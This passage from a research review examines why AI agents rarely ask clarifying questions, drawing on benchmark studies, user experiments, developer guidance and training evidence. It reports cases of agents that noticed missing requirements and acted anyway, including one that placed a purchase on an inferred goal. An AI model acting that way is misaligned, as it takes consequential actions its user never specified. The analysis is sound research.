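An easier test is to warn the agent that the task may be incomplete. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) took tasks from MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of many connected software tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software firm; and SWE-Bench Pro. It deleted one or two details from each task, producing 285 variants.

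The researchers then ran agents on each variant to measure the effect of the deletion. Without the missing detail, agents always failed in 121 variants, had mixed results in 94, and reliably worked the detail out in 70. HiL-Bench would have thrown out most of the second and third groups. Including them greatly changes the measured effect of missing details. On SWE-Bench Pro, the average success rate fell from 91% to 73% when details were missing and nobody could answer questions, and it recovered to 79% with a simulated user.

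Agents could ask this user questions through a tool called ask_user. Their instructions stated that an automatic grader would look for exact answers, that the task might lack critical information, and that they should use the tool to get it. The next table shows how often each model asked at least one question and the gain per question, which is the percentage-point rise in success rate from having a user, divided by the number of questions asked.

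| Model | MCP-Atlas: asked / gain | TheAgentCompany: asked / gain | SWE-Bench Pro: asked / gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% / 0.07 | 87% / 0.04 | 81% / 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% / 0.15 | 48% / 0.08 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% / 0.17 | 79% / 0.04 | 11% / 0.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% / 0.16 | 18% / 0.24 | 12% / 0.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% / 0.15 | 32% / 0.10 | 0% / none |

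On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gained 32 points from having a user, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions. It also asked without much regard to need. In a breakdown of its runs on TheAgentCompany, it asked in 74% of runs where the missing detail was essential and in 58% of runs where agents could reliably infer it. Since GPT-5.2 asks so readily, its weakness is in judging which questions are worth asking rather than in being reluctant to ask.

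GPT-5.2's largest advantage, a 22-point gain on SWE-Bench Pro, is probably inflated. Without a user, it solved none of the variants that Pu and colleagues classed as impossible without the missing detail, but solved all the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the supposedly impossible ones. Pu and colleagues probably used GPT-5.2's own runs to class the variants. If so, some of its gain came from another try at tasks it had failed by bad luck.

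### Why GPT-5.2 looks more willing to ask than its successors

GPT-5.2 asked questions in most of its runs here, while Trinh and colleagues describe later GPT models as leaving the asking tool "almost unused". The difference is smaller when questions are counted the same way. GPT-5.2 averaged between 1.0 and 1.7 questions per run across the three benchmarks, and GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro averaged between 1.0 and 1.8 per task in HiL-Bench. But HiL-Bench tasks have more missing details, and one or two questions, which are enough when one or two details are missing, are far too few when four are.

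Still, an agent that noticed all four gaps should have asked more. The prompt may be part of the explanation. Pu and colleagues warned their agents that information might be missing, so the agents had less to notice on their own. Trinh and colleagues do not publish their agents' instructions, so it is unclear whether those agents got a similar warning. But a warning isn't enough by itself. All of the models in the *LHAW* experiments received one, yet on SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and no other model asked in more than 12%.

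The tools for asking questions also differ. Pu and colleagues had a model check the agents' questions for faults, and it found some in 97% of the GPT-5.2 runs that contained questions. The most common fault was packing several questions into one. The simulated user in *LHAW* can answer every part of such a question. In HiL-Bench, the same question would fill at most one gap. If it was too broad, the agent would be told only that the question was irrelevant, which could well make it less likely to ask again.

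Between versions, OpenAI may also have changed how readily its models ask questions, and GPT-5.3 Codex is a specialist coding model. But the two tests had no model in common, so the effect of the version can't be separated from the effects of the tool and the prompt. Running GPT-5.2 on HiL-Bench would largely separate these effects.

### A user who is waiting and a user who is busy

Pu and colleagues also varied what the agent was told about its user, running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MCP-Atlas 300 times with each of three notes added to its instructions. The first note described a user waiting in a live session to answer, and instructed the agent not to guess. The second described a user who was working on other things but available. The third described a very busy user whom the agent should interrupt only if going ahead without asking would lead to a factual failure.

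| User described in the note | Questions asked | Gain in partial-credit score | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 266 | 25.6 points | 0.09 |
| Available | 241 | 23.8 points | 0.10 |
| Very busy | 124 | 16.7 points | 0.13 |

The agent asked the busy user less than half as many questions as the waiting one and kept about two thirds of the benefit. The 142 extra questions it asked the waiting user added 8.9 points, or 0.06 each, about half as much per question as the ones it still asked the busy user. It also asked more when the missing detail mattered more. Its average ranged from 0.99 questions per run, when the detail was essential and the user was waiting, to 0.22, when it could infer the detail and the user was busy.

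An agent with no sense of what was missing could not have cut its questions so selectively. This is good evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had at least part of the skill of recognizing when to ask, and that a sentence of instruction could change how much it used that skill. But besides indicating how valuable the user's time was, the notes told the agent when to ask. The experiment therefore shows that the agent could follow a policy on questions, but not necessarily that it could work one out from the value of the user's time.

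### Encouragement to ask

If a model can already recognize when to ask, encouraging it to ask should bring out that skill. Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested this with 500 problem reports from SWE-bench Verified. They had GPT-4o rewrite each report as a short summary without the important details, then gave coding agents either the summary or the full report. The agents also received one of three instructions: a neutral one that allowed questions if anything was unclear, a moderate one to check carefully that they had all the key information, or a strong one stressing that success depended on having every detail and that even minor ambiguities could matter.

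Each cell below gives the share of summaries the agent asked about, followed by the share of full reports it asked about. A perfect agent would score 100% and 0%.

| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% / 8% | 58% / 10% | 82% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% / 0% | 91% / 24% | 90% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% / 0% | 10% / 2% | 34% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% / 30% | 17% / 8% | 6% / 4% |
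| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% / 46% | 91% / 95% | 94% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Of the models in these studies, Llama 3.1 most clearly lacks the ability to recognize when to ask. When encouraged to ask questions, it asked twice as many, but it asked about complete reports as often as incomplete ones. Reducing the penalty for questions would make such a model ask more often, without improving its judgment about when to ask.

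Claude Sonnet 4 did nearly the opposite. Under strong encouragement, it asked about many more of the summaries and fewer of the full reports, so it could evidently tell them apart better than its behaviour under the neutral instruction suggested. Claude Sonnet 3.5 also had an ability that it mostly left unused, since the moderate instruction raised the share of summaries it asked about from 19% to 91%, though it also asked some needless questions. DeepSeek-V2 asked less the more it was encouraged, which neither view predicts.

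Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question. A separate experiment required questions and gave Qwen a special opening phase in which it could only ask them. It then asked an average of six questions per task, got more information from the simulated user than any other model, and solved significantly more tasks. So it could ask useful questions and use the answers. But Qwen had been told in its instructions that the user was holding back helpful details, so the result doesn't show that it could notice missing information unaided.

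All six models did significantly better when they had to ask questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports. These models are old by now. The test of whether they noticed missing information was easier than real work because the summaries left out so much that their brevity alone might have shown that something was missing. It was also harder, because the researchers counted only questions asked in an agent's first three turns. An agent that explored the code first and asked on its fifth turn would count as having missed the gap. Claude's low recall in HiL-Bench when it couldn't explore suggests that exploring first might have been the right approach.

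### Carrying on without a usable task

In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) stopped agents partway through a job, replaced the whole task description with the meaningless text "xxxx", and asked for the next step. The instructions allowed either one action or one question for the user. The 400 stopping points came from three simulated settings: household chores in ALFWorld, school science experiments in ScienceWorld and online shopping in WebShop.

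GPT-5.6-Sol, the newest OpenAI model in the study, took an action in 81% of its responses in ALFWorld, 37% in ScienceWorld and 95% in WebShop. It acted much more often when the situation suggested an obvious next step. For example, if an agent in ALFWorld had just picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe, the obvious step was to open the safe. GPT-5.6-Sol acted 99.7% of the time in situations like this, compared with 29% when the choice of object or destination was still open.

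Acting on such cues can be reasonable. The agent's earlier steps followed the real task, so they are evidence of what the user wanted, and opening a safe is easy to undo. A purchase is harder to undo. In one WebShop case, Qwen3.5-Plus noted that it had no stated goal, inferred from its own earlier click on grey that the user must have wanted a grey curtain, and placed the order.

Other models also recognized the problem and went ahead. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took 960 actions in WebShop, and for 920 of them it wrote in its reasoning that the requirements were missing. A separate model judged that all 920 actions depended on those requirements. This is hard to explain as a failure to notice. GPT-5.6-Sol rarely wrote that requirements were missing, but its visible reasoning was typically only about a hundred characters long, so this is weak evidence about what it had recognized.

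A second experiment ran whole tasks from the start, with descriptions that were damaged but still readable. An agent that asked a good question received the full original task. Across five models and 2,250 attempts, 82% contained no question. Not all of these were failures to ask, because many of the damaged tasks were still clear enough. In ALFWorld, for example, "put a kettle in the shelf" became "kettle shelf", and GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate fell only from 95% to 90%.

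The ScienceWorld tasks were missing more important information, such as the rule for which box to put an object in after measuring it. GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate fell from 84% with the full tasks to 52% with the damaged ones. It asked nothing in 59 of the 62 cases where it succeeded with the full task but failed with the damaged one. That proportion was almost bound to be high, because an agent that asked a good question received the full task and then had little reason to fail.

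GPT-5.6-Sol asked nothing in 79% of these ScienceWorld attempts, but when it did ask, it always obtained the full task. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also got the full task every time it asked. Agents that can recognize a gap but usually don't act on it would be expected to ask few questions, nearly always about what is missing. However, Liu and colleagues gave credit for any question about the missing requirement, which is a lower bar than HiL-Bench's.

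### Penalties stated in the prompt

If incentives shape what models do, stating better incentives in the prompt might correct the behaviour. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tried this with abstention in *Honesty over Accuracy*. They told 11 models to maximize their expected score, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty of L points for a wrong answer, where L was 1, 5, 25 or 100.

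A model with a chance p of being right expects p − L(1 − p) points from answering, so it should answer only if

p > L ÷ (1 + L).

The threshold is 50% when L is 1 and just over 99% when L is 100. A model that adjusted to the penalties would answer "I don't know" much more often as they rose.

No model ever abstained on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The test covered 11 models, 1,273 questions and five conditions, including one without a penalty, for a total of about 70,000 answers. Error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. At the highest penalty, even a model that was wrong only 6% of the time would average about −5 points per question, while declining every question would have scored 0. The models rarely abstained on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. On GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, a few models abstained more often when wrong answers were penalized. GPT-4o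 declined 5% of the questions with no penalty and 21% at the highest penalty, and DeepSeek-Chat's rate rose from 2% to 11%.

Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that the models answer out of ingrained habit, not because they lack the capability to abstain. The MedQA result alone can't establish this. A model that had high confidence in all its answers, including the wrong ones, would also keep answering despite the penalties, because it would lack the ability to recognize when it might be wrong. The models' response on GPQA fits either explanation, since harder questions could make uncertainty both more common and easier to detect.

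One of the paper's examples is better evidence of a habit of answering. A word problem gives one employee's pay rise but not the other's, and asks for their combined salary. With a penalty of 5 for a wrong answer, DeepSeek-V3 observed that the second rise was unspecified, noted the penalty, and drafted "I don't know" as the safest reply. It then assumed that both salaries had risen by 40% and answered 99,076.92, which the grader marked wrong. The task was underspecified, and the model identified exactly what was missing. But this is a single example, and the paper also gives a case in which DeepSeek-R1 considered a similar doubt and abstained.

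The incentive view concerns the rewards a model received in training, which a line about points in a prompt doesn't change, so the failure of stated penalties doesn't count against it. The failure does suggest that developers can't expect to fix the problem by stating fairer penalties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its behaviour a great deal when a note told it when to interrupt a busy user, whereas the models in this experiment had to work out a policy from the numbers. This may explain the different results, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to prove it.

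### Missing skill or learned habit

The best evidence that models do not recognize when to ask comes from models that ask freely but badly. Llama 3.1 asked about complete and incomplete reports alike, most of Claude Opus 4.6's questions on HiL-Bench's software tasks were off target, and GPT-5.2 asked almost as often when it could have inferred the answer as when it could not. Disincentives to asking can't explain any of these failures, because the models asked despite them.

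If a model recognizes when to ask in one setting but not in another, a learned habit is a better explanation than a missing skill. Claude Sonnet 4 became more willing to ask and more accurate when encouraged, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash described the missing information but acted without asking. The few accurate questions from GPT-5.6-Sol, and from the GPT models on HiL-Bench's software tasks, are weaker evidence for the same explanation.

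Su and Cardie offer what looks like the most direct evidence that models answer out of habit even when they can recognize ambiguity. They gave ten older models 1,000 factual questions. When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most of the models correctly labelled 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply asked to answer, even the models that sought clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest, because most models also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous. Some of their apparent recognition was therefore just a readiness to call things ambiguous when someone raised the possibility. Showing the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less, although it did not help them recognize ambiguity.

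The headline results help least in choosing between the two views, because they would look the same whether the models failed to notice a gap or noticed it and went on. These results include the drop in tasks solved on HiL-Bench, the 82% of attempts without a question, the lack of any abstentions on MedQA, and Qwen 3 Coder never asking a question.

Both explanations therefore seem to be right about some models, and sometimes about the same model on different work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked reasonably well about databases and poorly about code. Penalizing questions less could help quickly where a model has the skill but doesn't use it, and would mostly add unhelpful questions where it lacks the skill. Even when the cause is clearly habit, it is hard to tell where the habit came from, because developers who deliberately taught a model not to bother people would get much the same behaviour as developers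 who never thought about questions.

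## The view that questions burden users and should be limited

An agent that rarely asks questions may be behaving as its developers intended. Pu and colleagues describe three ways questions burden users. A question interrupts users, who have to leave other work and remember what the task was about. It delays the job if the agent waits for a reply. A stream of questions can also wear down users' confidence in the agent.

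A brief interruption can cause a long delay. The official needs perhaps twenty seconds to explain what counts as an overcrowded school, but if the agent asks at six in the evening and the official reads the message at nine the next morning, the ranking arrives fifteen hours late. In a chat, both burdens are small because the user is already reading and waiting. They matter more when an agent works alone for an hour, because the user handed over the task to think about something else. The loss of confidence is more speculative, since Pu and colleagues assert it without measuring it. They also leave it to later research to estimate the value of the user's time.

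### When a draft is better than a question

An agent can also guess and show the user a draft. If the draft is wrong, the user can say so, and may find that easier than answering a question about work that doesn't exist yet. The rule for asking that compares q − p with c treats a wrong guess as a total loss, which overstates the loss when the user can correct it.

Suppose the agent always succeeds once it knows what the user means. A question then costs c, the burden on the user. A guess costs nothing if it is right, which happens with probability p. If it is wrong, the user notices with probability d and pays k for the correction, including the extra wait. A user who doesn't notice loses the whole value of the result, which is 1. The agent should ask when

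(1 − p) × (1 − d + d × k) > c.

As before, the agent has a 0.4 chance of guessing right, and asking has a burden of 0.05. If the agent writes its assumption above the ranking, the official is sure to notice a wrong one (d = 1), and a new ranking takes a minute (k = 0.06, say). The expected loss from guessing is then 0.6 × 0.06 = 0.036, so guessing is slightly better. If the agent doesn't state its assumption and the official has a one-in-five chance of noticing a wrong one, the expected loss rises to 0.49 and asking is far better. Asking is also better if the agent states its assumption but takes all afternoon to produce the ranking, which might raise k to 0.5 and the expected loss from guessing to 0.3.

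Drafts therefore suit work that is quick to redo, easy to check and reversible, such as choosing the colours of a chart. Irreversible work can push k above 1. If an agent cancels a traveller's flight, for example, explaining what they meant won't get the seat back. The argument for drafts also depends on agents stating their assumptions, but Wen and colleagues found that research agents more often left them unstated.

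### How users react to questions

The formula depends heavily on whether users notice mistakes, and an experiment with 180 people suggests that they often don't. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had people use a chatbot for everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock or renting an apartment. Half got a recommendation straight away, and the other half first answered two questions about their preferences, each with two options. Everyone saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement listed on the same screen. For example, the brief required a lock to arrive within one week, but the recommended lock took two.

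People who were asked no questions accepted 39% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, and correctly described the fault in only 38%. If d is 0.38 and the other numbers stay as in the quick ranking, the burden of a guess is about 0.39, nearly eight times that of a question. Real users may be more careful, because these requirements came from a made-up scenario. But an agent's silent assumption is probably harder to spot than a breach of a requirement shown on the screen.

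People who answered the questions were more satisfied (5.3 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale) and felt that the assistant understood their needs better (5.4 against 4.9). Only 17% agreed that answering took extra effort. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups, so two relevant questions did not cause the loss of confidence that Pu and colleagues expect from excessive questions, though ten might.

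People who had answered questions also spent about 26 seconds less reading each recommendation and 21 seconds less deciding what to do with it. These figures exclude the time they spent answering, but they suggest that a question can make up for some of the effort of answering it. Requests for changes based on personal preference fell from 19% of recommendations to 11%.

However, people who answered questions saved some of that time by checking less. They accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations, compared with 39% in the other group. They accepted 60% when the fault was in a part of the decision that a question had covered, and 43% when it was elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes people feel that the assistant has dealt with the matter, though a recommendation that follows their stated preference could also reassure them. Either way, users don't notice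 this harm, so they wouldn't complain about it. The harm would be smaller with a more reliable assistant, since the study deliberately made two in three recommendations faulty.

These results are evidence against the prediction that extra questions leave users no better off, at least when an agent asks a couple of good questions about a purchase or a trip. They are weaker evidence about an agent that interrupts a programmer during other work.

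### Answers that arrive late

Correcting an agent usually takes more work the further it has got into a task. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, using 84 of the tasks from which Pu and colleagues had removed details. They disabled the tool for asking questions and supplied the missing information partway through, as if the user had just remembered it. They set the timing as a percentage of the number of actions the same model needed with complete instructions.

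The table shows the share of tasks that agents solved in at least one of three attempts. A task with a missing goal didn't specify what to produce, one with a missing input didn't specify which data or file to use, and one with a missing constraint left out a rule or threshold.

| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Complete from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
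| **MCP-Atlas** | | | | | | | |
| Goal | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Input | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| **SWE-Bench Pro** | | | | | | | |
| Goal | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Input | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| Constraint | 56% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 81% |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal 10% of the way through a task raised success by 38 points, compared with 4 points halfway through. If the burden of a question on the user is equivalent to 5 points of success, asking about the goal is worthwhile at the 10% mark but not at the midpoint. The agent has little time to ask, because these tasks take only 6 to 20 actions and the 10% mark falls on the first or second.

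Delay did much less harm on SWE-Bench Pro, where learning the goal at the 90% mark still raised success by 25 points. On these software tasks, late information about goals, inputs and constraints was always better than none, although Gulati and colleagues write in their abstract that an answer after the midpoint is worse than no answer. The best support for their claim is the drop from 33% to 25% for inputs on MCP-Atlas, which amounts to about two cases out of 28. The data are noisy in general. Agents that learned a missing input at the 10% mark on the software tasks did better than agents that had it from the start, probably by chance.

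The experiment gives an upper limit on the value of asking, because the agent received correct and complete answers without having to notice that anything was missing. In a separate test, agents could decide whether to ask questions during 300 sessions of simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, typically at the midpoint, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Questions at those points would come too late for most missing goals on MCP-Atlas, but timing made little difference on the office tasks because agents mostly failed even with complete instructions.

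A developer who wants fewer interruptions would do the least harm by discouraging late questions, which usually help less than early ones and take at least as much of the user's time.

### Questions from deployed coding agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stopped to ask questions in about 500,000 sessions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it. The software company Cosmic gives the rates as 16.4% of turns for questions and 7.1% for interruptions.

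These counts don't show whether users wanted the questions, and Anthropic acknowledges that some may have been unnecessary. When Claude Code stopped by itself, it did so 35% of the time to offer a choice between approaches and 13% of the time to clarify a vague or incomplete request. When users interrupted, 32% did so to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. A timely question would presumably have obtained some of that missing context. Annoyance at questions isn't among the common reasons for interrupting, but that is to be expected, because an agent that has asked a question has already stopped.

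Users seem to want fewer stops as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They apparently preferred to let the agent work and step in when something went wrong, which fits the view that questions burden users. But an approval request mostly asks the user to confirm what the agent already plans, so these figures don't show that users also want fewer questions about information the agent lacks.

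An agent can also do most of this work as a draft for the user to correct. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, so a user soon sees a wrong guess. Among nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But the risk grows with the number of actions. If every action carried the same 0.8% risk, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible action. In practice, such actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, such as emailing customers, where an agent has more reason to ask first.

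### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Both companies' published guidance discourages needless questions but makes an exception when the consequences could be serious. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025, 27 October version) says a model should assume that users want what an average, reasonable person would want, and avoid "unnecessary or trivial clarifying questions". If the request is still unclear, the model should make a safe guess where it can, state its assumptions and ask where appropriate. Agents should be more cautious when a misunderstanding could do irreversible damage. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also says agents should fill in details themselves while keeping control of the effects of their actions.

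OpenAI also recommends agreeing on the limits of a task before starting it. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London. The agent replies with the dates, the hotel area, a $4,000 budget and its assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights, and asks whether that sounds right. This lets the user fill several gaps at once, while changes still require little rework. OpenAI warns against repeatedly asking users to confirm trivial actions, because they may get into the habit of approving everything. The drop in checking that Zheng and colleagues observed after only two questions makes it plausible that clarifying questions could also make users less careful.

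Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) tells Claude to ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity". Anthropic also lists asking more than necessary on simple agentic tasks as a habit that makes Claude annoying and less useful, and warns against actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm. Neither company's guidance specifies a numerical penalty for asking a question, so whoever designs the training has to choose one.

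### Beam's penalties on questions

Reflection AI released Beam, an open-weight model that anyone can download, in November 2026. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), part of the training used tasks such as customer service, in which a simulated user held back details and the model had to ask for them. The model then started asking needless questions in ordinary conversation as well. The incentive view predicts this over-asking when a simulated user replies and questions carry no penalty.

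Reflection AI responded by changing the reward for helpfulness in chat. A reward model was already comparing each response with one from another model and converting its verdict to a score between 0 and 1. The team added two graders. One flagged unnecessary content, including follow-up questions, and the other flagged withheld content, including "clarifying instead of answering" and unwarranted refusals. Each grader produced a factor that multiplied the score:

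reward = preference score × factor for unnecessary content × factor for withheld content.

Training also subtracted a penalty for length. Because the factors multiply the score, a flagged question takes more points from a better response. Reflection AI does not publish the factors, but if the factor for a flagged question were 0.6, a response that would otherwise score 1 would lose 0.4, and one that would otherwise score 0.25 would lose 0.1.

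The team used each flag's precision, the share of flagged responses in which human labelers found the same fault, to decide how heavily the flag should count. Presumably a more precise flag counted for more. This is a sensible guard against unreliable graders, but precision doesn't measure how much a question burdens the user or how valuable the answer is. A grader that was nearly always right about a trivial annoyance could penalize the model more than one that was usually right about a serious failing.

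The chat training also used only the user's first message from each conversation, so it did not measure any benefit from asking questions, as is true of other single-turn ratings. Reflection AI gave Beam partial credit for saying it didn't know the answer to a factual question, but describes no similar credit for asking a useful question in chat.

The report includes a formula for how quickly such a reward changes a model. If a share π of responses shows some behaviour, and its reward exceeds that of the alternatives by g, measured in standard deviations, then

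rate of change in the log-odds of the behaviour ∝ g × π × (1 − π).

A penalty large enough to make g negative makes the behaviour rarer, and the decline is fastest when about half of the responses show it. The formula treats all instances of a behaviour alike, so penalties on questions would make useful ones rarer too, unless the graders could tell them from needless ones.

Reflection AI reports that the penalties reduced follow-up questions and clarifications, but it gives no figures and reports no test of whether useful questions disappeared too. Few useful questions may have been lost, because the chat prompts were mostly general-knowledge and advice questions, which often need no clarification, and the penalties did not apply to the tasks with a simulated user. The final Beam model also learned from a second model that specialized in agentic work. But the original problem arose when a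 habit spread from agentic tasks to chat, and a habit of not asking could spread back the same way. Testing the model before and after the penalties on agentic tasks that lack necessary information would show whether it did.

Beam is good evidence that developers sometimes deliberately penalize questions after seeing a model ask too many. A low rate of questions is therefore not enough to show that anyone overlooked the value of asking, or that the penalty was the right size.

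Developers can also account for the burden of questions in training by making the simulated user impatient. This does not necessarily teach an assistant to ask better questions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) compares an assistant trained with a patient simulated user to one trained with an impatient one. When both had to ask a patient user the same number of questions, the assistant trained with the patient user obtained 1.06 hidden details per answer, while the other obtained 0.74.

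### A price that reflects the stakes

Supporters of the incentive view can accept most of this. If a question burdens the user by 0.05, training should penalize the agent by about 0.05 for asking it. They object to penalties that ignore how much harm a mistake would do.

A fixed penalty can be wrong in this way even when it matches the user's burden exactly. Suppose training scores a success as 1 and any failure as 0, and subtracts 0.05 per question. An agent that is 97% sure which of two restaurants the user means will not ask, because the answer could add at most 0.03 to its expected score. That is reasonable for restaurants, but the agent will also not ask when it is 97% sure which of two flights to cancel. If cancelling the wrong flight does 50 times as much harm as a success does good, the answer is worth 0.03 × 51 = 1.53, about thirty times the burden of the question.

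A defender of limits could fairly reply that developers can't estimate the stakes of every task, and that the same penalty for every question is right for the great majority of actions, which are easy to undo. But developers don't have to train a model to be equally reluctant to ask in every situation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked far fewer questions when a note described the user as very busy than when it described the user as waiting to answer, so an instruction can limit questions where needed. Developers can also recognize many irreversible actions by type, such as payments, deletions and messages to other people, and could remove the penalty for questions asked just before them. Reflection AI describes no such exception for Beam, although a model would seldom need one when it is only answering questions in a chat.

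## Whether training is what makes models ask less

According to the incentive view, models ask fewer questions than they otherwise would because of how developers train them. A low rate of asking can't establish this, since a model may have asked just as rarely before that training. A proper test would compare how often the same model asks before and after the training, or how often copies of one model ask after being trained with different rewards.

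With preference ratings, the claim that training makes models ask less depends on four steps. Raters must mark questions down, the reward model must learn to do the same, training on its scores must make questions rarer, and the model must still ask less when it works for people who would have replied. With an outcome reward, an automatic check replaces the raters and the reward model.

### The same model before and after preference training

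Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*. They took 300 real conversations in which one person had an expert role: a supporter helping someone in distress, an English teacher, or a volunteer asking for a charity donation. Each time the expert was about to write, the researchers showed a model the conversation so far and had it write the next message instead, so that models and people responded to the same context.

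GPT-4 then sorted the messages. A clarification, such as "What do you mean by overcrowded?", checks the meaning of something already said. A follow-up asks for more information about what was said, and "Which year's results should I use?" is closer to this type. An agent with an incomplete task may need either.

In the emotional-support conversations, human supporters wrote clarifications in 3% of their messages and follow-ups in 28%. GPT-3.5 wrote follow-ups in 11% of its messages and no clarifications. In the English lessons, it asked almost as many follow-ups as the teachers but far fewer clarifications. Training could have caused these gaps, but so could anything else that distinguishes GPT-3.5 from a person.

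To isolate training, the researchers took Mistral 7B, a small open model, through two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations. The second was DPO on UltraFeedback, a collection of rated responses. They saved ten versions of the model during each stage, had each version write the supporter's messages, and measured how well its choices matched the human supporters' choices, using Cohen's kappa:

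κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A model that asked as often as the supporters did, but at random points, would have a kappa of about 0. Kappa showed no trend during supervised fine-tuning. During DPO it fell as training went on, with correlations of −0.70 for follow-ups and −0.78 for clarifications.

This finding is widely cited. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024), for example, cites it as the only source for its claim that RLHF probably inhibits asking. But kappa measures whether a model asks at the same points as a person, not how often it asks. The rates of asking are more mixed. The table also includes Llama 7B models that another team had trained on people's ratings and choices. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm commonly used for RLHF.

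| Who wrote the supporter's messages | Clarifications | Follow-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 3.05% | 27.87% |
| Mistral 7B after supervised fine-tuning | 0.47% | 20.03% |
| Mistral 7B after DPO | 0.93% | 15.99% |
| Llama 7B before either stage | 3.01% | 15.59% |
| Llama 7B after supervised fine-tuning | 2.24% | 15.21% |
| Llama 7B after DPO | 2.11% | 11.21% |
| Llama 7B after PPO | 2.58% | 12.12% |

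Preference training lowered the rate of follow-ups by 20% to 26% in all three comparisons. This is moderately good evidence of an effect, although the margins of error for the two Mistral figures overlap. Clarifications rose in two comparisons and fell slightly in the third, but the counts are too small for these changes to mean much. The test had at most about 1,100 supporter messages, so Mistral's apparent doubling is a rise from roughly five clarifications to ten.

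The Llama models' kappa for clarifications (multiplied by 100) fell from 14 to 5 after DPO and to 7 after PPO, while the rate of clarifications hardly changed. If that drop is real, preference training made the models worse at choosing when to clarify without making them clarify less often, which fits the missing-skill view better than the incentive view. Emotional support is also an odd setting for testing whether training makes models ask less, because supporters ask follow-ups partly to show interest. An agent that stopped asking those questions might still ask about a missing threshold.

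### Why conversation logs can't isolate training

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) later studied real use instead of simulated messages. They analysed logs from Bing Chat and from WildChat, a collection of conversations that people agreed to share in return for free access to OpenAI's models. They report in their abstract that the models were three times less likely than humans to clarify and sixteen times less likely to follow up.

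Those humans are the models' own users, who clarified in 6% of their messages, while the models clarified in 2% of theirs. But users and assistants have different jobs, and the goal is the user's. The paper's example of a follow-up is a user replying to a story with "Can you make it longer?" An assistant would have little reason to send such a message, so the sixteenfold ratio for follow-ups is poor evidence about questions that seek missing information.

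In a third set of logs, MultiWOZ, people played the assistant, which allows a fairer comparison. These human assistants asked for clarification in 2% of their messages, the same rate as the models. Users still wrote more follow-ups than the assistants did, but only 1.7 times as many, a smaller gap than with the models. The tasks differ too, since MultiWOZ consists largely of bookings and travel enquiries, where an assistant knows in advance that it will need a date and a price range.

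The logs give some reason to think models should ask more. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their messages to models, compared with 3% of messages to human assistants. Models also supplied more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. When a model covers several possible needs at once, it may be doing so instead of asking a question.

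The logs are not enough to explain why the models behave as they do. They don't include an untrained version of the same model talking to the same users about the same tasks. They also don't include Bing Chat's system prompt, the hidden instructions a company gives its model before a conversation. If Microsoft had told the model to answer directly, the logs would look much the same as if raters had taught it to.

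### What raters and reward models prefer

The first step in the causal argument is that raters mark questions down. The best direct evidence comes from UltraFeedback, the ratings used to train Mistral. Shaikh and colleagues found that 13.77% of the preferred responses in it contained a question, compared with 18.35% of the dispreferred ones.

The difference is statistically very clear because the dataset is large, but it isn't big. Each pair has one preferred and one dispreferred response, so a response containing a question was the preferred one in

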